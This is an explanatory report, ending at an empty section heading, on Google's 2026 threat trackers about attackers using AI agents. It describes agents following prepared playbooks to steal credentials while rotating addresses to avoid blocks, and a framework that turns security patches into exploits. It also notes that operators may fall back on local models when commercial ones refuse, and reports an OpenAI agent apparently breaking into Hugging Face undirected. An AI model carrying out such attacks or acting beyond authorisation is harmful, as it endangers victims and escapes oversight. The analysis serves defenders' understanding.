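# Google's Q3 2026 AI Threat Tracker: hackers' use of AI agents and the evidence for it

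## What Google reported in September 2026 and how it gathers its evidence

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks threat actors, the people and groups behind hostile activity on computer networks, whether they work for a government or for money. On 8 September 2026 it published "From Prompting to Autonomy – The Evolution of Adversarial AI", the third-quarter edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series on how threat actors use artificial intelligence. The edition deals with misuse of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and of other companies' tools. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the edition covers activity GTIG tracked in the second quarter, April to June.

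GTIG's central claim is that attackers have gone from asking chatbots for help to running AI agents, which are language models that receive a goal and a set of tools and then work without a new prompt at each step. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* quotes GTIG's description of systems "making dynamic decisions without the need for human oversight". In the lead case, a suspected criminal used agents to steal thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours. GTIG also reported that a criminal group had poisoned software that developers download, that extortionists had stolen companies' own AI models, and that intruders had run AI workloads at their victims' expense. State-backed groups were using AI in more of their work. Online influence campaigns had changed less. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises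 GTIG as finding that AI had made their translation and writing quicker without producing a major leap. However, GTIG had not seen agents carry out the whole process of finding unknown software flaws and exploiting them against real targets.

Much of the evidence comes from Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, which investigates break-ins for clients by examining the victims' own systems. Google says Mandiant spends more than 450,000 hours a year on these investigations. According to CyberInsider, the September edition also drew on GTIG's tracking of threat actors and on activity that Google's platform defences detect.

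Google publishes the tracker roughly every quarter, and each edition updates the last. The 12 February 2026 edition, also titled *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), covered the final quarter of 2025. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, helped produce that edition. Each edition is named for the quarter in which it is published, so the "Q3" tracker mostly describes the spring, and its newest second-quarter events were ten weeks old when it appeared.

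### A chatbot, a script and an agent

Suppose a walking club wants the opening hours of forty cafés along a footpath. The club's secretary pastes the text of one café's web page into a chatbot, asks for the hours, copies the answer into a spreadsheet and repeats this for the other cafés. The chatbot reads each page, but it does nothing more until the secretary types again.

A script is a program that follows the same steps every time it runs. A member who can code writes one that opens the forty pages in turn and copies the text beside "Opening hours". It finishes in seconds, but if a café has redesigned its page, the script copies a blank each time until somebody rewrites it.

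With an agent, the secretary states the goal once and gives the model access to a browser and the spreadsheet. The agent opens the first page, finds the hours, enters them and moves on. On the ninth page the hours appear only in a photograph of the door, so it reads the photograph. The eleventh site is down, so it searches for the café's social media page instead. It repeats this cycle of planning, acting and reading the result until the spreadsheet is full. It may enter last summer's hours without signaling any doubt, and nobody is watching to catch the mistake. For a bigger job the club could use a multi-agent framework, software that divides the cafés among several agents and coordinates their work.

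Speed alone does not prove that an attacker used an agent. Hackers have relied on scripts for decades, as GTIG acknowledged in the passage Gizmodo quoted, and scripts are also very fast. Agents differ from scripts in how they handle the unexpected, so the best evidence of an agent is a record of software that met an error and changed its approach while no person was typing.

The term "autonomous" also needs care. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) describes agents coordinating parts of an attack under human direction, which seems to contradict GTIG's phrase about human oversight. Both descriptions can fit the same operation, because a person can choose the target and write the instructions, then leave the agents unsupervised. Security researchers use "human in the loop" only when someone directs or approves steps during the attack.

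### The vocabulary of a break-in

An intrusion has several stages. The attacker scans for weak systems, breaks into one, steals credentials there, uses them to reach other machines and removes data. An agent may handle one stage alone and have no part in the next, so a claim about autonomy means little unless it specifies the stage. The usual records don't capture this well, because they log a scan the same way regardless of who or what ran it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity into a standard framework of attacker behaviour. Every observation fitted a category, but the framework had no entries for the behaviours that distinguished the most dangerous actors and determined their speed and scale.

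A credential is a password, key or token that grants access to an account or service. Attackers value credentials because someone who can log in doesn't need to break in. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* attributes 83% of compromises in the second half of 2025 to identity compromise, in which an intruder uses someone's legitimate access.

When an attacker does need a software flaw, an agent that exploits patched flaws has a much easier job than one that discovers zero-days. A zero-day is a flaw that somebody exploits before the software's maker has issued a fix, so finding one means discovering something the maker has missed. A patched flaw, which specialists call an n-day, has a published fix that many organisations have not yet installed, and attackers can learn from the announcement where to look. In the incident known as React2Shell, Google saw threat actors exploit flaws in a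 popular software framework within days of disclosure.

GTIG gives a cluster of activity a UNC number, short for "uncategorised", when the same people are probably behind it but GTIG cannot yet tie them to a fully identified group. For example, GTIG assesses that UNC6508 is connected to the Chinese state or its interests, which Google calls "PRC-nexus" or, more plainly, China-linked. One group can have several names, so counting names overstates the number of attackers. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) gives three for a single criminal group: TeamPCP, Altered Spider and UNC6780. Google also has newer code names, and SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) matches some of them to the old ones, such as Midnight Neptune for the North Korean cluster UNC1069.

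### Five kinds of evidence

The September edition bases some findings on evidence from a victim's machines, some on evidence from the attacker's machines, and some on Google's records of what people typed into Gemini.

Incident response provides the strongest evidence. Mandiant's investigators work on the systems that were broken into, so they can establish what the intruder did, in what order and how fast, and can sometimes recover files the intruder left behind. The six-hour theft comes from such a case. But Mandiant sees only victims who notice an intrusion and hire it, and they are unlikely to be typical. Its investigators may also find an agent's instructions without learning how often a person stepped in from elsewhere. Google also chooses which details of a client's case to publish. EconoTimes' *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) pointed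 out that Google named neither the suspect nor the organisation, gave no exact count of credentials and did not explain what became of them.

Attackers sometimes leave their own servers open to the internet, where researchers can read the contents. GTIG found a platform called Recon this way, and CyberInsider reports that it held more than 23,800 stolen secrets. An exposed server can reveal the whole design of an operation, including tools that victims would never see, but it provides weaker evidence of what the operation achieved. Instructions show how someone meant a system to work, and stolen keys in a database show that thefts took place, but neither proves that the agent carried out those thefts alone. This method also misses attackers who secure their servers properly, so its findings over-represent careless ones.

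Provider logs, an AI company's records of what users asked its models to do, let Google see an attack while it was still being prepared. Google used them to describe a China-linked espionage group that tried to design an automated attack framework with Gemini. SiliconANGLE reported that the group got no further than the attempt and that Google disabled the assets tied to it. Incident responders could not have found this case because there was no victim.

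The logs also have gaps. Once a user copies an answer out of Gemini, Google may never learn whether the code ran or against whom. Intent can be hard to judge because honest security testers ask many of the same questions. In its May 2026 tracker, Google described a cluster called UNC2814 that posed as a security tester to get help with research into software flaws. Users' identities are also uncertain. Mitchell recounts how people trying to copy Gemini's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk hid behind proxy systems, fraudulent accounts and other people's credentials.

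The largest gap in Google's evidence is attackers' use of other companies' models. According to Mitchell, one China-linked group put its questions to several companies' models, and Google's logs can hold only the Gemini share of such work. Anthropic has the same problem. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic's staff disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, all of them involving Claude. Nobody's logs cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run out of the maker's sight. GTIG suspects UNC6508 of running such a model inside victims' cloud accounts. If more attackers run their own models, Gemini's logs will come to cover only those who don't bother to hide.

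Malware analysis, which means taking a hostile program apart to learn what it can do, is good for tracing how malware changes. GTIG told The Hacker News that TeamPCP's credential stealer SANDCLOCK, in use in March and April 2026, had no features aimed at AI tools, whereas its successor DUSTMAKER did. Analysts can be confident about such a comparison because they have both programs. They can't learn from the code alone how many machines a program reached or whether its techniques worked. Some malware is never used in an attack. In the November 2025 tracker, Google separated PROMPTFLUX, which it labelled experimental, from programs it had observed in operations, and it is worth asking which group any new sample belongs to.

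GTIG also watches the black markets where criminals trade accounts and tools. Mitchell reported that average prices there for stolen access to AI services more than doubled during 2026. The increase is decent evidence of demand, though a supply shortage would also raise prices. Prices don't show who bought an account or what the buyer did with it, and criminals may advertise goods that don't exist.

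### The limit GTIG put on its own claim

Press accounts disagree about the report's most important caveat. CyberInsider reports that GTIG had not observed threat actors running end-to-end autonomous pipelines to discover and exploit zero-days against real-world targets. Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* also ties the caveat to zero-days. eSecurity Planet says much more broadly that Google had not observed any fully autonomous, end-to-end attack, and SiliconANGLE also states the caveat without mentioning zero-days.

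An agent that got in through a patched flaw, stole a database and left, all without human help, would contradict the broad version but not the narrow one. The narrow version is probably closer to what GTIG wrote, since reporters drop qualifiers far more often than they invent them. If so, GTIG did not deny that an agent might already have run a whole attack using known weaknesses. It also did not claim to have caught one doing so. In its lead case, the attacker broke into the victim's cloud systems before setting up the agents.

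"Has not observed" also depends on what GTIG can observe. An attacker who ran an open-weight model on private hardware, against a victim who never called Mandiant, could escape all five kinds of evidence. The caveat reflects only what GTIG had seen by September 2026. On 16 November 2026, GTIG published the next edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), titled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

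Google has a financial interest in how readers interpret these findings. It sells security services, so it gains when customers are alarmed. The September edition links near the top to a demonstration of its threat intelligence product, and Google promoted the November edition with a post, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), that presents a Google product as the answer to autonomous attacks. But Google also makes Gemini, which is why SecurityWeek placed it on both sides of the conflict. As Gemini's maker, it would prefer the misuse to look small and well under control. The admissions that state-backed groups use Gemini and the caveat on zero-days each go against one of these interests, which makes them somewhat more credible.

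Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Gemini's logs and Mandiant's case files stay inside Google, and readers see only what GTIG selects from them. Malware is the main exception. According to SecurityWeek, two of TeamPCP's programs, Shai-Hulud and Miasma, are publicly available, so other researchers can check GTIG's claims about them against the code.

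## Incident response: thousands of credentials stolen in six hours

In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant investigated a break-in at an organisation that Google has not named. The intruder, probably a criminal after money, got into the organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it as a base for stealing other people's credentials. The intruder left much of the work to AI agents and stole thousands of credentials in under six hours.

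ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* gives the fullest account of the method. The intruder gave an AI coding chatbot a simple prompt and a set of instruction files prepared in advance. Many such chatbots can run the code they write. The files, written in a plain-text format called Markdown, served as playbooks with written procedures for the chatbot to follow, which may be why a simple prompt was enough.

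The AI used these to plan, build and run a pipeline, a chain of programs in which each passes its results to the next. The agents scanned for vulnerable systems and collected credentials. When a step failed, they looked for the fault and carried on. They also kept changing the internet address their traffic came from.

The intruder probably used one organisation's computers in an operation where AI agents stole credentials from many other victims. Google's term, "third-party credentials", could also mean passwords for outside services that the organisation itself had stored. But the intruder kept changing address, which there is little reason to do when only reading a victim's own files, and John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, called the operation a mass exploitation campaign.

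### Who broke in, and when

ITPro's article contradicts itself on how the attack began. According to its opening sentence, attackers used AI agents to compromise a cloud resource and then carry out the theft. According to a later passage, the threat actor compromised the cloud infrastructure in order to deploy the agents. If the opening were right, AI would have handled the attack from entry to theft, which would make the case much more alarming.

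The later passage is almost certainly correct. SiliconANGLE writes that the actor "first broke into" the infrastructure and then assembled the agents. EconoTimes, *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* (Lojo, 2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* give the same order. All four relied on Google's report, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, but they are unlikely to have all misread the same passage in the same way.

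Infosecurity Magazine counts the six hours from a point after the intruder had compromised the cloud infrastructure, so the figure excludes the break-in. None of the coverage explains how the intruder got in or how long they had been inside before the agents started. A stolen password or key is a reasonable guess, since most intruders in Google's cloud figures got in that way.

The coverage contains two other errors. SecurityWeek attributes the theft to TeamPCP, the criminal group that poisons software packages. No other outlet does, and Google named no suspect. The Hacker News and SiliconANGLE both describe TeamPCP separately, and SecurityWeek probably merged two neighbouring passages. Techzine names two of the instruction files, but CyberInsider lists files with those names on the Recon server, which GTIG found separately and nobody has tied to this case.

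### What the agents did on their own

The table separates the intruder's part from the agents' part, and notes what the published accounts leave open at each step.

| Step | Who did it | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into the cloud environment | The intruder | The method and the date |
| Preparing the instruction files | The intruder | Whether the intruder wrote them, bought them or had an AI model draft them |
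| Setting the goal in a prompt | The intruder | Whether more prompts followed |
| Planning and building the pipeline | The chatbot, guided by the prompt and files | How much the intruder corrected |
| Scanning and collecting credentials | The agents | Which weaknesses they used |
| Fixing errors and changing addresses | The agents | Which errors came up, and whether any defeated them |

Reports differ on how much the intruder did once the agents were running. SiliconANGLE says that the troubleshooting and address changes ran without an operator. CyberInsider says that the agents needed no continuous human input, which leaves room for occasional corrections by the intruder. CyberInsider's weaker claim is safer because, in ITPro's paraphrase of Google, the instructions "enabled" the AI to do these jobs without manual intervention, which doesn't prove that it always did.

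The troubleshooting is the best evidence that these were agents and not scripts, but no account of the case gives an example of an error that the agents fixed. One example would be stronger evidence of their independence than the six-hour figure.

The intruder's skill is also hard to judge. ITPro reports that the framework let the actor work at a scale and speed usually associated with larger, better-resourced groups. The actor could equally be a novice who gained an expert's reach from the framework or an expert who wrote what they knew into the instruction files and no longer has to repeat it. The coverage gives no figure for what a larger group would have managed in the same time, so readers cannot check the comparison.

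### Why the traffic looked legitimate

Internet traffic carries the IP address of the machine that sent it. Security software checks these addresses against lists of known offenders, and a criminal who scans from a rented server can soon end up on one. The agents' traffic came from a real organisation's cloud environment, whose addresses were presumably not listed. Cloud addresses are also hard to block in bulk because ordinary businesses run their websites and apps from the same ranges, so a company that blocked them all might cut off its own suppliers.

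Changing addresses dealt with a separate problem, which is that many systems block a sender that makes too many requests in a short time. If the same requests come from several addresses, no single sender seems to send an unusual number.

The disguise was imperfect, since anyone who examined the requests could still recognise a scan. CyberInsider says only that the arrangement potentially made the traffic harder to distinguish from normal activity. The organisation that owned the cloud environment had the best chance of noticing, because its machines were running unfamiliar programs and sending traffic to unfamiliar systems. Lojo therefore advises companies that manage cloud services for others to watch for unusual computing use. A target that investigated would have traced the address in its records to the organisation, not the intruder.

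None of this depends on AI. A hijacked cloud environment also saves attackers from building their own infrastructure, as eSecurity Planet points out, but it would do the same for a criminal using scripts. The agents contributed by managing the address changes alongside their other tasks.

### How fast the theft was

Google has not given an exact count, so any rate is hypothetical. If the agents took 3,000 credentials in six hours, they would have averaged 500 an hour, or about eight a minute. But SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that the actor used the tools to "plan, build, and execute" the campaign in that time, so the six hours include more than the theft. If planning and building took four hours, the agents would have collected the 3,000 credentials in two, at 25 a minute. The real pace was probably uneven, since one badly protected server can hold hundreds of credentials in a single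 file.

Once written, a script could match either rate. Writing it and fixing it when it breaks is slower, and until recently that took a programmer. If AI saved significant time in this case, it was probably in writing and fixing the script.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, infers that the same work would take a person days. That is plausible, but Google did not measure how much time the agents saved. A fair test would time a skilled attacker working on the same targets with the same instruction files but without the agents. An attacker with good ready-made tools might need much less than a day.

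An older case gives a rough idea of the human pace. Permiso's *Agile Approach to mass cloud credential harvesting and crypto mining sprints ahead* describes an attacker who was developing malware to harvest cloud credentials. Between 15 June and 11 July 2023, the attacker deployed eight versions, about one every three days, while also building infrastructure for a coming campaign. This fits the Alliance's estimate of days. However, Permiso recorded dates, not hours of work, and the attacker may not have been working for much of that time. One of the two pieces of software may also have been much harder to write than the other.

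Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes an earlier case in which attackers also used language models to automate credential harvesting. They went from a developer's local environment to full administrative control of a cloud platform in under 72 hours. That time isn't comparable to the six hours in the 2026 case, because the earlier group was working its way deeper into one company, while the 2026 agents were collecting what they could from many systems.

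The six-hour figure also leaves out the time the intruder spent preparing the instruction files. If writing and testing them took three weeks, the first campaign took three weeks and six hours, which would make the agents look much less impressive. A second campaign using the same files on new targets would take six hours, and anyone who bought the files could also skip the three weeks of preparation. We can't tell from a single case whether intruders are reusing or selling such files, but repeat use would be a bigger change than one fast theft.

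### Whether speed alone is a new threat

According to CyberInsider, GTIG's researchers considered the campaign significant because the agents could combine existing techniques quickly and independently. They did not claim that the agents had invented anything. The evidence for the speed is good because it comes from incident response. It is less clear whether a familiar attack becomes a different threat when it runs faster.

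Lojo argues that the speed of the attack matters because in many companies an alert waits in a queue until an analyst can look at it. An analyst who reaches it the next morning may still be in time to stop an intruder who works by hand over several days, but an attack by agents that finish in under six hours will already be over. eSecurity Planet adds that the time between successful steps may also shrink, so a machine may try a stolen password sooner after the theft.

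But the extra speed makes a difference mainly to organisations that would have caught a slower attack, and many would not have. Particle News, summarising Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* report, gives a median dwell time (how long an intruder stays in a network before anyone notices) of 14 days in 2025. An organisation that takes two weeks to notice an intruder loses its data whether the theft lasts six hours or three days. The median may be a poor guide to this case, because stealthy campaigns pushed it up and a mass scan is easier to detect.

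Some parts of cybercrime were also too fast for people before this case. The same summary reports a median of 22 seconds between the first break-in and a second operator taking over the access. Nobody can read an alert, understand it and act on it in that time, so companies couldn't rely on a person to interrupt the handover.

Probably almost none of the third parties would have had more warning if the attack had been slower. A human attacker could have spent days writing the software on a private computer, where no victim could see it, and then run it against each target as quickly as the agents did. The organisation whose cloud the intruder used might have had more warning, because the agents' work was visible there for up to six hours and a slower intruder's work might have been visible for longer.

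So the theft itself was not unusually fast for an automated attack, and the argument for a new threat has to rest on how such attacks are prepared. If agents make attack software easier to build and repair, the same criminal can run more campaigns and start them sooner after a maker publishes a fix, while many systems still lack it. Lojo takes a similar view, that the main risk is faster exploitation of known weaknesses rather than the discovery of new ones. The six-hour case is consistent with this view, but one campaign can't show that campaigns are becoming more frequent.

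*AI risk and resilience* (2026), published by Google's Mandiant in the same month as the tracker, describes the language model in such attacks as "a participant rather than an advisor". Yet Mandiant did not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and it traced the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures. Both statements can be true, because the agents took part in this theft but still needed a cloud environment that someone had failed to protect and a large supply of credentials within reach.

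For that reason the useful defences are mostly familiar. CyberInsider advises restricting cloud credentials tightly, replacing any that have leaked and monitoring unusual use of computing power. But companies now have to act faster. If a company replaces its leaked keys only once a week, an automated attacker has several days to use them. A key that expires after an hour may be worthless by the time a thief sorts through the stolen credentials.

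### What Google has not disclosed

Besides the names and the exact count, the coverage omits how many third parties lost credentials, what kinds of accounts the credentials opened, and whether anyone warned the owners. "Thousands" could mean 2,000 credentials from a few careless companies or 9,000 from across the internet, which would be very different attacks. Some of the passwords may have been duplicates or out of date.

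The omission of the AI model's name is more important. If the chatbot was a commercial service, its provider may have a timestamped record of the intruder's prompts. That record could show whether the intruder entered a single prompt or kept directing the agents through the afternoon, which is the main uncertainty about their independence. It could also show whether the model refused any requests and, if so, how the intruder got around the refusals. An open-weight model might have left no such record.

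Google doesn't say what happened to the credentials, and investigators only suspect that the intruder wanted money, so the motive remains uncertain. One working credential can do a lot of damage. In a separate case at a global healthcare organisation, Mandiant traced suspicious cloud activity to a single long-lived developer credential. If even a few of the thousands stolen here were as useful, the six-hour theft may have led to other intrusions that nobody has yet connected to it.

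## Attackers' exposed servers: Recon and exploit_agent

Mandiant reconstructed the six-hour theft from a victim's systems. GTIG found two other agent systems, Recon and exploit_agent, on servers that attackers had left open to the internet.

An attacker's exposed server can contain code, settings and victims' data. It rarely contains the operator's name or, unless the software kept a log, a count of how often the software worked.

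In July 2026, an exposed server showed how attackers had automated break-ins at sites running WordPress, a popular program for building websites. *WP-SHELLSTORM Exposed* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the attackers used known flaws and planted hidden ways back into thousands of sites.

### Recon: from agent files to a dashboard

Recon, which GTIG described in the September edition, searched for systems and keys worth attacking. It ran on a command-and-control server, a machine from which an attacker directs an operation. CyberInsider lists some of the contents: files named AGENTS.md, KNOWLEDGE.md and agentic_vuln_research.md, and folders named "memory" and ".openclaw".

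Software developers use AGENTS.md for instructions that an agent reads at the start of each job. The other two files probably held background facts and material on using agents to find software flaws. The last folder's name suggests that Recon's operator adapted OpenClaw, a free program that anyone can download to turn a language model into an agent running on their own machine. That would take much less skill than building an agent system from scratch.

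The memory folder may be the most informative item. A language model retains nothing from one session to the next, so an agent that works for weeks has to write down what it has tried. Those notes could show the agent changing its approach after meeting an obstacle, or a person correcting it. CyberInsider gives only the folder's name, so it is unclear whether the folder held any notes.

Recon later appeared as a production dashboard ("production" is developers' term for the version in real use). Investigators normally get a single snapshot from an exposed server, but here they could see that somebody had kept working on the system. The dashboard also suggests that the tool had produced something, since people seldom build one otherwise.

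The dashboard could organise and validate more than 23,800 secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. Validating a secret means trying it to see whether it still opens the account, since owners replace keys and old ones expire. The number that still worked would be a better measure of the damage than the total, but CyberInsider doesn't give it. It also doesn't say whether Recon's agents gathered all the secrets or the operator loaded some from lists bought elsewhere.

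Recon's dashboard suggests that a person was meant to read the results, since software that passed each key straight to another agent would have little need for a dashboard. The operator probably left the searching and sorting to the agents and chose which accounts to use or sell, so Recon is better evidence of automated reconnaissance than of an automated attack.

### How exploit_agent turns a fix into an attack

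exploit_agent, which GTIG reported on 16 November 2026, automates a later stage than Recon does. It was on an exposed staging server, a machine where an attacker keeps tools and stolen data between steps. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that exploit_agent was connected to several language models, both leading commercial models and models running on hardware the operator controlled.

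The system relies on fixes revealing the flaws they repair. Suppose a booking plugin, an add-on for websites, lets any visitor download the customer list because its programmer forgot to check who was asking. When the maker publishes a version that adds the check, anyone who compares it with the old version can infer that the old download function has no such check. Sites that haven't updated still let anyone download their customer list.

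Whenever a maker of popular web software announced a patch, exploit_agent compared the old and new code, inferred what flaw the patch had fixed, drafted an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and ran it automatically.

People have worked this way for years. Faisal (2026) writes in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* that getting from a fix to an exploit took days or weeks when someone had to study each patch by hand. Ordinary software can list the changed lines in seconds. The analysis was slow because an update may contain hundreds of changes, most of them unrelated to security, and an expert had to find the one that mattered and work out how to abuse the old version. Exploit_agent gives that job to the models.

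Faisal also describes an excerpt that Google published, in which the system examines the access controls of Spectra, a WordPress plugin. Access controls are the rules about who may do what, such as the check missing from the booking plugin. The excerpt shows the system reasoning about a real product that many sites could be running, but it doesn't show what happened next.

The coverage doesn't explain why the operator used several models. The operator may have used a local model for routine comparisons because it costs little to run, or as a fallback when a commercial model refused a request. With this mix, providers could log only the requests sent to the commercial models.

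### Whether the exploits worked

The server held data taken from victims, so somebody had certainly broken into real websites. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the data pointed to French sites in media, entertainment and education.

However, the data doesn't prove that attackers gained access through the AI's exploits. Otto and Riley both list other tools on the server, including scripts for guessing passwords. A guessed password gives access to a website without any exploit, so some or all of the French data could have been obtained that way. The server also had scripts for installing webshells, small hidden programs that let an attacker control a website later, and one for deleting webshells that rival attackers had left. Neither Otto nor Riley says whether exploit_agent or a person ran these scripts.

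Matthews reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (2026) that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Matthews writes that the system could "attempt" to exploit weaknesses, and that some AI-generated exploits failed. Faisal is less careful and calls the exploits "working", as does Inside IT's *KI-Agent entwickelt Exploits erstmals voll automatisch* (2026), a Swiss report in German. That word doesn't appear in the phrases that reporters quote directly from Google. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* quotes Google as saying that the agents "automatically develop exploits", which would be true even if most of the exploits failed. But Google also wrote of automated "exploitation", a word security specialists don't usually use for a failed attempt.

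Other attempts to write exploits with AI in 2026 had mixed results. After two flaws in the programming language PHP were fixed on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. Riley reports that researchers, including some at the security company Huntress, used language models to produce working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut's print management software within a day of disclosure. Those researchers had the expertise to recognise a bad answer, whereas many of the people posting PHP exploits may never have tested theirs.

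Exploit_agent ran the exploits it wrote, so in principle it could have learned from its failures. But no account gives an example of it repairing an exploit, so it is hard to know whether it behaved as an agent at this step or just ran each draft once and moved on.

The operator may not have needed a high success rate. If 5,000 sites run the same outdated plugin, one working exploit can compromise them all, while nineteen failed ones only use some computing time and risk being noticed. Given what language models could do by late 2026, some of exploit_agent's exploits probably worked, but the public evidence doesn't establish that.

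A French site's own records could settle the matter if they contained a request that matched an exploit on the attackers' server and arrived soon after the relevant patch. Such records may well exist, because GTIG says frameworks of this kind sacrifice stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. Inside IT says the November edition also draws on Mandiant's incident response work, but no account connects a Mandiant investigation to exploit_agent.

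### A comment in Russian

Google did not attribute exploit_agent to any group or state. Otto reports that the description of the hackers as Russian-speaking is based on Russian-language comments in the code. Comments are notes for human readers that the software ignores. The one reporters quote, in a configuration file, is an instruction to whoever is setting up the system to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat".

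This would be an odd private reminder for a programmer to write. It sounds like an AI coding assistant warning its user not to paste keys into their conversation. If an assistant did write it, the operator had probably been talking to it in Russian, which would be decent evidence of the operator's language. It could also be a developer's instruction to customers who kept asking for help in a group chat. The comment would then show the language of the developer and the expected buyers, and the person attacking French websites might be only one of those buyers.

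On either reading, the comment isn't evidence of the attackers' nationality or of government backing. Millions of people outside Russia speak Russian, and anyone can copy Russian code or add a misleading comment. The headline of Stevenson (2026), *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack*, therefore goes well beyond the evidence. It calls the AI Russian because a few comments were in Russian, although the models could have come from anywhere.

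The concentration on French sites in a few sectors suggests that a person chose the targets or supplied a list. Popular web software runs in every country, so a system that attacked any outdated site it could find would normally have victims all over the world. However, this server may have held only one batch from a larger set of victims.

### Testing the "first fully automated cyberattack"

Otto quotes Google as saying that, for the first time, attackers had used such tools to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation" with no human involved. The claim covers finding a flaw and exploiting it. An intruder who wants data must still take it, often after stealing credentials and reaching other machines.

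Several accounts extended the claim to the whole attack. Otto writes in the opening sentence that there was no human in the loop at any stage of the intrusion, and Faisal writes that no human was involved at any step. But people set the system up, and the comment about the keys was written for a person to act on. The password and webshell scripts may also have needed someone to start them.

The headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Google says autonomous AI tools can now exploit fresh patches in minutes*, gives a speed that none of the other accounts supports for exploit_agent. Riley and Faisal mention minutes only for a different campaign, in which an intruder already inside a network took control of it that quickly. According to the article's browser title, the AI was also "kicking out rival attackers", but Otto and Riley attribute that to a script found beside it.

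Other outlets kept closer to Google's wording. Riley's headline is about turning patches into exploits, and Inside IT calls exploit_agent the first case of its kind that GTIG has observed. Arghire's (2026) *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* also limits the autonomy to one part of the attack, though the phrase "real attacks" in its title implies more about the results than Google disclosed.

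Google itself encouraged the broader reading by titling its post promoting the November edition *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). The Hill's *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (2026) quotes a company statement that attackers now scan updates, identify the flaw and build an attack "all without human involvement". The same article reports that Google's analysts put the threat at Stage 5 of their scale, which still involves at least one human operator.

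These statements are compatible if the operator chose the targets, supplied the keys and then left exploit_agent to turn a patch into an exploit on its own. "Without a human in the loop" would be a fair description of that arrangement, but "without human involvement" would not, because a person would still have been conducting the attack.

The word "first" is also questionable. In the six-hour theft, agents had already scanned for vulnerable systems and collected credentials with little or no human input. If they got those credentials by exploiting known flaws, they had automated a good part of an attack months before GTIG reported exploit_agent, which added the ability to write a new exploit from each patch.

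An OpenAI agent had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026. Nobody appears to have directed it. Otto points out that the agent did not seem to be aiming at specific targets, so whether it counts as an earlier automated cyberattack depends on whether an attack needs a hostile person behind it. Politico's story on exploit_agent seems to have assumed that it does. Texty.org.ua (2026), a Ukrainian outlet, kept Politico's caution in its summary, calling the attack "probably" the first fully automated one. In Russia, Kommersant (2026) left out the "probably" but called the attack "targeted", which excludes the Hugging Face incident.

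This is the first time Google has seen attackers use AI to get from a published patch to a launched exploit with nobody directing the steps. It may not be the first such case, since a more careful attacker could have run a similar system earlier. The finding is significant even if the operator did everything else by hand.

### Patched flaws and the September caveat

In the September edition, GTIG probably meant only that it had not observed fully autonomous pipelines that find and exploit zero-days in use against real targets. Exploit_agent works from patches, so it doesn't contradict that claim. Riley presents it as a reversal by taking the claim to cover all fully autonomous attack pipelines.

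Google's phrase "vulnerability discovery" could be misleading here. The software's maker had already found each flaw and changed the code that contained it, and exploit_agent worked backward from that change to identify the flaw.

Someone looking for a zero-day may have to search a million lines of code that contain no flaw an outsider can reach. A patch narrows the search to the lines that changed, and release notes or other people's research may explain what those lines do. Riley reports that GTIG expects attackers to find it more efficient to use language models on patched flaws than on zero-days, because the material to study is finite.

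Testing is also easier, because an attacker can install the old and new versions on a private machine and try the exploit on both. An exploit that works only on the old version has almost certainly hit the flaw that the patch repaired. Software can run this check thousands of times without a person judging the results. The accounts don't say whether exploit_agent tested its exploits this way before running them on victims.

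A website's owner can fix a patched flaw by installing the update, and exploit_agent could not exploit the booking plugin's missing check on a site that had done so. GTIG's John Hultquist said in Google's statement on the November edition that attackers mostly pursue "known, unfixed issues", but with much greater speed and scale. When attackers needed a week or two to study a patch, an owner who updated every Friday often did so in time. If a system starts on each patch as soon as it appears, a fix published on Monday leaves that owner exposed for four days.

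GTIG thinks it highly likely that threat actors will keep using such frameworks, partly because new exploits are easy to add. The same method could occasionally uncover a zero-day, because developers sometimes fix a flaw in one place and miss the same mistake elsewhere in the program. A model that understood the fix could look for the remaining mistake. Every site running the program would be vulnerable to it, including those that had updated promptly. There are no reports that exploit_agent found such a flaw.

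## State-backed groups in Gemini's logs and victims' networks

Google has not named a government in connection with the six-hour theft or exploit_agent, and the coverage of Recon doesn't name one either. The September edition also describes groups that GTIG connects to states, and three of the China-linked groups did more than ask a chatbot for help. One tried to design an agent, another worked on software to automate break-ins, and GTIG suspects that a third, UNC6508, installed a language model on its victims' computers.

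### An agent designed with Gemini

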